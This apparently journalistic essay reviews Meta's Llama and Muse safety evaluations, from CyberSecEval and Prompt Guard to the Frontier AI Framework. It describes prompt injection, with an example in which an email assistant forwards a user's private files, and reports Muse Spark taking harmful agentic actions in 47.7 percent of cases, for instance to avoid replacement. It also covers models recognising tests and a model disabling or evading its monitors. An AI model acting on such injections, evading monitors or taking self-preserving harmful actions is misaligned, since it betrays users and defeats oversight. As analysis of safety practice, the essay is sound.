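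The 53 percent compliance figure is harder to interpret. Many of the prompts present the user as a researcher or security tester, and the models helped most with ambiguous tasks, such as finding the machines on a network, which defenders also do. Some of the compliance is therefore legitimate help. An independent review, *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), calls CyberSecEval the longest-running family of security tests for language models, but notes that the first release includes no statistic for agreement between raters. In the blog post, Meta mentioned only "meaningful cybersecurity risks" and gave both percentages only in the paper.

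Willison thought Meta had chosen the wrong problems. He considered prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, far more important than insecure code or help for attackers. For example, an assistant that summarises email might obey a message telling it to forward the user's private files. Willison found that Meta mentioned prompt injection only once in the release, in its guide for developers, and wrongly described it as "attempts to circumvent content restrictions". That describes a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker, whereas the user is usually the victim of prompt injection. He suspected that Meta, like everyone else, did not know how to fix the problem.

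Meta added prompt injection tests to CyberSecEval 2 in April 2024, and in July it released Prompt Guard, a small filter that classifies text as harmless, an injection or a jailbreak. In the July post, Meta correctly defined injections as instructions in data from untrusted sources. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Prompt Guard caught 99.5 percent of injections that resembled its training examples, but only 71.4 percent of the indirect ones from CyberSecEval, which are hidden in documents and emails. Willison's hunch was mostly right, since an attacker who can send a hundred emails needs only one to get through.

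### How developers became responsible

With Llama 3, Meta called its method "a system-level approach to responsibility". System-level safety means putting safeguards, such as filters, around a model as well as training the model itself. Meta wrote that this "puts the developer in the driver's seat".

This approach makes sense because a novelist's writing tool and a homework helper for children need different rules, and Meta cannot know which one a developer is building. But it also leaves developers much of the work. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks the terms of online platforms, reproduces a passage from the Llama 4 model card stating that the models are "not designed to be deployed in isolation". Microsoft Azure's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* includes Meta's text saying that developers "should deploy" Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield, a filter for insecure code. Meta also makes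 developers responsible for safe use in languages beyond the twelve it supports, and for extra testing if they give the model more than five images at once. Meta's later page, *Llama Protections*, advises developers to add other safeguards to Meta's own because no single filter catches every risk.

A developer who follows all this advice may end up with a safer product than Meta could have built. But developers can also loosen the filter or switch it off if it annoys customers, and someone who downloads Llama to do harm will never install it. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) in effect accepts this limit. It recommends Llama Guard to cloud companies that host the model and want to block misuse, but does not present it as protection against attackers who run their own copy. For those attackers, Meta's case depends on how much the model can help them.

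### The uplift tests of Llama 3.1

Meta ran trials with people to measure whether Llama 3.1 405B would help people carry out cyberattacks or chemical and biological attacks. In its July 2024 safety post, it reported that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in either area. The details are in the papers.

For the hacking trial, Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees, half experts in attacking computer systems and half novices with other technical jobs. Each had an hour for a practice break-in with ordinary internet access, then another hour for a different one of similar difficulty with Llama as well. Novices completed 22 percent more phases of the attack with the model and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6 percent fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole practice break-in.

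The team acknowledged that a trial like this could detect only large effects. Everyone also did the unaided challenge first, so some of the novices' improvement may have come from practice. Other things may have held them back, such as having to wait for the model to finish long answers so that observers had a complete record. With 31 novices, a 22 percent gain could be chance or a real advantage. Meta accurately said that it had not detected a meaningful uplift, but the trial does not rule one out.

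In the weapons trial, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no relevant training and others had a moderate amount. Control teams used only the internet. The rest also had Llama 3 models with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, detail, ability to avoid detection and likelihood of success, and the teams with Llama did not score significantly higher. Meta concluded from this that releasing the models carried a low risk.

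Giving the teams search tools and a library was sensible, since a determined attacker could add them too. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not give the number of teams, the scores or the margin of error. It mentions a calculation showing that the sample was large enough, but not how large an effect the sample was meant to detect. It also does not state whether Meta had removed the models' safety training for this trial. An attacker could remove it, and Wan and colleagues did so when they tested Llama's ability to write deceptive messages. The trial tested only planning, although Meta described it in the blog post as a test of whether the model could help people "plan or carry out attacks".

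Other early studies reached similar results. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and found no significant increase in risk in any study that compared using a language model with using the internet. It also noted that an attacker needs more than knowledge. But these studies were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) points out that a well-known RAND Corporation trial had 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023.

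Later trials show what Meta could have added. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a study in which novices worked on tasks such as cell culture through the summer of 2025. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from three companies, with their safety filters off. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the size and weaknesses of the company's own trial. The trial had only 20 participants, one unusual result strongly affected the averages, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

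Reflection compared its model with Kimi K3, another open model, whereas Meta had used the internet as its baseline. Reflection's comparison shows what one more release adds to what people can already download, but it gets easier to pass as open models improve. Each new model could add little to the one before, even if the series as a whole adds a great deal to what someone could do with a search engine.

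### Llama 4: fewer results and a new meaning of "bias"

In the Llama 4 post, Meta reported no chemical or biological results. It listed the familiar tools and described a new one, Generative Offensive Agent Testing, which simulates a moderately skilled attacker over a long conversation so that human testers can look for less familiar problems. In the model card passage that ConductAtlas quotes, Meta is more specific about the dangers and names three "critical risk areas": weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), child safety, and help with cyberattacks. The passage describes what Meta tests for but not what it found. The July 2024 post, by contrast, gave a conclusion about weapons, and readers could look up the method in a paper.

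Meta did publish figures on political bias. It wrote that leading language models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics because of the text available on the internet, and that it wanted Llama to explain both sides. It said Llama 4 refused to answer questions on such topics less than 2 percent of the time, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3. The share of cases where the model answered a question from one side but refused its counterpart from the other had fallen below 1 percent. Llama 4 also gave answers with a "strong political lean" half as often as Llama 3.3, and about as often as Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

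A model that will criticise one party's candidate but not the other's has a fault, and the figure on unequal refusals is a reasonable way to measure it. Meta's other claims are hard to assess. Meta did not give its questions in the post, define a strong lean or say how often either model showed one. Matching Grok is evidence of neutrality only if Grok is neutral. Llama 4's drop in refusals does not establish neutrality either, because a model can answer every question and still favour one side.

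404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* objected that Meta was specifically concerned with a lean to the left, although researchers have long found that AI systems discriminate against minorities by race, gender and nationality. The Llama 4 post has no figures on that kind of discrimination. In February 2023, Meta said in its LLaMA post that the research paper contained tests of the model's biases and toxicity, and that it was publishing them "to show the model's limitations".

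## When Meta said it would withhold a model: the Frontier AI Framework

In July 2024 Meta reported that Llama 3.1 gave attackers no meaningful uplift, but it did not say how much uplift would have stopped the release. It answered that question on 3 February 2025 in its Frontier AI Framework, where it committed to keeping some models from the public and, in the worst case, to stopping their development (Meta, 2025).

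Meta had already promised to write such a document when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement between AI developers, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Meta published its framework shortly before the next summit, in France.

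### From outcomes to a decision

Meta starts from the disasters it wants to prevent, not from a list of abilities that a model should not have. It reasons that the same ability can serve good and bad ends, and that the outcomes to avoid change more slowly than the technology. An outcome has to meet four criteria:

- Plausible: Meta can trace a causal path to it and simulate at least one scenario along the way.
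- Catastrophic: the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: nobody can yet bring it about at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill using existing tools.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the damage at once, or have no feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

The framework lists six outcomes. Three concern computer crime: automated break-ins to well-protected corporate networks, automated discovery and use of unknown software flaws before defenders can fix them, and fraud large enough to do widespread economic damage. The other three concern weapons: known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact in the hands of people with low or moderate skill, known biological weapons of high impact in the hands of skilled groups, and biological weapons with new properties.

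For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, in which a particular kind of attacker completes an essential part of the path to disaster. It then works out which abilities a model would need to make that possible, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology. Testing begins on an early version of the model. If the model is weak on those abilities, Meta carries on training and keeps watching. If it is strong, Meta tests whether the model would let the attacker complete the scenario. If that essential part stays out of reach, so does the disaster. The results put the model at one of three risk thresholds:

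| Threshold | What Meta has found | What Meta does | Who has access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stops development | A small number of experts |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable one | Does not release the model | A core research team |
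| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Releases the model | Depends on the release plan |

Suppose Meta trains a model that it plans to publish with open weights. An early version answers biology questions as well as a specialist, so Meta runs an uplift study. Teams with the model do much better on the tasks in a weapons scenario than teams without it, but no team completes the whole scenario. The model is therefore at the high threshold. Only the core research team may use it while Meta adds mitigations, such as fine-tuning it to refuse dangerous requests. If a second risk assessment finds that the remaining uplift is no longer significant, a leadership team may approve the release or ask for more tests or changes. Otherwise, the model stays inside the company.

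In this example, Meta wants to publish the weights, which makes the model harder to safeguard. Some of the mitigations Meta lists, such as filtering out misuse and blocking users by location, work only while Meta runs the model, and outsiders can fine-tune away a model's refusals. Meta promised to test each model with the release plan in mind and to allow for tools an attacker might add, but it did not specifically commit to testing what an attacker could do by retraining the model.

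The framework sets no numerical boundary between "moderate" and "high". Meta explains in a footnote that evaluation methods cannot yet produce definitive figures for uplift, so experts advise and senior decision-makers approve the final assessment. This is a fair description of the science, since Meta's own hacking trial with Llama 3.1 was too small to detect anything but a large effect. But without a numerical boundary, two reasonable executives could put the same model at different thresholds, and nobody outside Meta could show that either was wrong. For any model below the critical threshold, senior decision-makers may also weigh its expected benefits against its risks.

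### The objections

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, responded in the week of publication. It called Meta's acknowledgement that some models may be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession", but criticised the details.

Its sharpest objection was to the word "uniquely", which leaves unclear whether a model uniquely enables an attack if another model would also enable it, or if a small group of human experts could design the same weapon.

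Meta answers the question about other models in its appendix, but not reassuringly. A model is critical if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that once one downloadable model can enable an attack, a second model with the same ability is not critical. Meta's definition of an uplift study has a similar effect, because the control group may use "textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models", so the baseline rises with each release. Meta has a better answer to the question about human experts. Its scenarios specify how skilled the attacker is, so a model that would let novices make a weapon can still be critical even if specialists can already make one.

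The Center for AI Policy also read the framework as requiring a model to have every enabling ability before it reached a threshold, so a model that helped with only one important step would not reach one. That is a fair reading of the critical threshold, since Meta considers whether a model uniquely enables a scenario only after finding that it has all the abilities. But the Center overlooked the high threshold, which a model can reach by significantly improving performance on "key capabilities or tasks".

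A provision that the group did not raise seems more troubling. When a model enables a scenario, Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers that would still prevent the disaster. If it finds any, it adds new scenarios to the framework and reassesses the model, whose rating can then drop from critical to high. The logic is sound, because an attacker who is stuck at a later step has not caused a catastrophe. But Meta would be rewriting its own test while the release of an expensive model depended on the result.

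Nothing in the framework rebuts the complaint that Meta considered only misuse, since all six outcomes need a human attacker. The Center for AI Policy found it strange to leave out agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when experts expected them to be a major trend that year. Meta mentions deception by models only as something that could make test results unreliable, and it treats automated AI research as a way of making a model more capable.

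Outsiders also lacked the details needed to check an assessment. Meta withheld the full steps of its scenarios and the complete lists of enabling abilities while it considered how to balance transparency against security. That concern is reasonable when the subject is weapons, but it does not explain why Meta did not name the executives who decide or promise to publish each model's rating. The Center for AI Policy concluded that self-governance was not enough, since nothing in the United States at the time required Meta to keep its safety promises.

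### "Not optional"

In the newsroom post that introduced the framework, Meta wrote that open sourcing AI "is not optional", because American leadership depended on it. But the framework lets Meta choose whether to open source a model, and rules it out for any model above the moderate threshold. The two documents are compatible if "open sourcing AI" means the general practice and not the release of every model, but Meta did not explain this in the post. It mentioned risk thresholds and mitigations, but not that it might withhold a model or stop developing one, which is the most important commitment in the framework.

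Meta also repeated its older argument that openness helps it manage risk because outsiders assess its models independently. But they can do this only after a release, and the framework concerns disasters whose damage is immediate or irreversible. Their findings come too late to inform the decision to release that model, though they can improve the decision about the next one.

Two months later Meta released Llama 4 without mentioning the framework in the launch post. Publishing the weights of Scout and Maverick implied either that Meta had put both models at the moderate threshold or that it thought the framework did not apply to them. Either is possible because Meta defined the framework's scope in two ways. It covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones according to the introduction, but only models that exceed them according to the appendix. Under the narrower definition,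 a company that stays slightly behind its rivals never has to use its framework.

### Version 2

Meta rewrote the framework in April 2026 and renamed it the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Its change log dates version 2 to 7 April. Meta announced the new version the next day in the AI blog post *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), as it launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights.

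The instructions attached to the thresholds are softer in version 2. At the critical threshold, "Stop development" became "Develop with mitigations", and at the high threshold, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The wording changed more than the substance. The first version allowed Meta to release a high-risk model once mitigations had brought the risk down to moderate, and version 2 requires the same reduction before deployment. The rules on access did become looser. Meta had limited high-risk models to a core research team, whereas it now promises "heightened access controls" and other security protections.

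At the same time, Meta made it easier for a model to count as high-risk. The main test is now whether the model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being "a material factor" in it. Meta kept "uniquely enable" only in part of the definition of critical. It also changed the baseline for the "net new" criterion to what people could do with existing tools but "without access to general-purpose AI". These changes fix most of the problem with "uniquely", since a model can be a material factor in an attack even if another model would have worked as well. The old baseline remains only in uplift studies, where the control group may still use existing AI models.

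Meta now treats loss of control as a separate risk area, which it defines as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, with no feasible way to regain it. Meta tracks two ways this could begin. Developers might lose the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment, because AI research speeds up and outpaces their tests or because the model behaves differently when tested. Or they might lose the ability to monitor a model in use, because it disables its monitors or learns to evade them. Meta listed nuclear and radiological risks, and AI control of machines such as drones, for further study.

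Version 2 also fills some gaps in the first. It includes numerical tests. A model that can solve 75 percent of the simple hacking challenges in any category within ten attempts provisionally counts as high-risk until it has been tested on harder ones. For open weights, Meta must now consider attackers who retrain the model, and must train the model on dangerous subjects to estimate how capable it could become. Version 2 also makes the chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk responsible for decisions. The chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads the lab that builds the models, so an executive with a strong interest in releasing a model helps decide whether it is safe.

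### Muse Spark and the promised documents

Meta promised in version 2 to publish a preparedness report for each frontier release, with test results, mitigations and the reasons for its decision. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April 2026, twenty days after the launch.

Muse Spark scored well above human experts in tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to a weapons scenario, so it rated the chemical and biological risk as high before mitigations. It then added refusals, tools to detect persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of users' behaviour, and rated the remaining risk as "moderate or lower". On BioTIER, a test of hazardous biology questions, the finished system refused or answered safely 98 percent of the time. The framework's example of an acceptable result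 is 80 percent, or 40 percent when the questions come with typical attempts to get around the safeguards.

Meta did not mention the high rating in either of its blog posts of 8 April. In the launch post, Meta wrote that Muse Spark was safely within its limits for every frontier risk it had measured, "given its deployment context". That is consistent with the report, but the claim depends heavily on that context. Meta can monitor users over time only because they reach the model through Meta's own service. Meta also left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment, on the grounds that users had no access to the weights. Its conclusion therefore does not cover a downloadable version of the model.

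Meta rated the risk of loss of control as moderate or lower, but its standard for this risk looks weak. One test, Agentic Misalignment, measures how often a model working as an agent takes harmful actions, for instance to avoid being replaced. Version 2 gives a rate of 50 percent as an example of the most that Meta would accept. Meta reported 47.7 percent for Muse Spark, against zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The limit dates from the day before Muse Spark's launch. That does not prove Meta chose it to fit the model, but a model can meet it while misbehaving in almost half of the cases. The problem was also fixable, since Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) gives a rate of 1.1 percent for the next version.

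Good test results also mean less if a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had tested. Meta disclosed in the launch post that the model often identified "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should be honest because it was being evaluated. In follow-up work, Meta found signs that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or had influenced the launch decision. Meta judged that this was no reason to delay the release.

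Meta has published reports, as promised, for several later models. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a mode in which several copies of the model work together on a problem, and places it at the same thresholds as Muse Spark. The July report covers Muse Spark 1.1, which is much better at hacking challenges than its predecessor. Meta's October launch post, *Muse Wonder* (2026), also links to an evaluation report.

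Muse Glimmer, the small model with open weights, fell outside the framework. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a page from a company that redistributes compressed models, reproduces Meta's explanation that Glimmer is not "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence". These are the ratings before mitigations for the three models:

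| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybersecurity | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) | High | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower (inferred) | Moderate or lower (inferred) |

Meta tested Glimmer only for chemical and biological risks and inferred the other two ratings from Muse Spark's. Meta argued in part that Glimmer is less capable than larger open-weight models that people can already download. The same comparison with existing models made "uniquely enable" so permissive, but Meta also tested Glimmer directly on the obstacles that usually stop attackers and reached the same rating.

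In version 2, Meta promised to publish a model spec describing how it intends its models to behave, including whether they accept being shut down. It would then report how well each model follows the spec. A search found no published spec, though one may exist. In the April report, Meta measured Muse Spark against what it called "an internal behavior specification", and it used the same specification for Muse Spark 1.1. The reports give the scores but not the full text of the specification.
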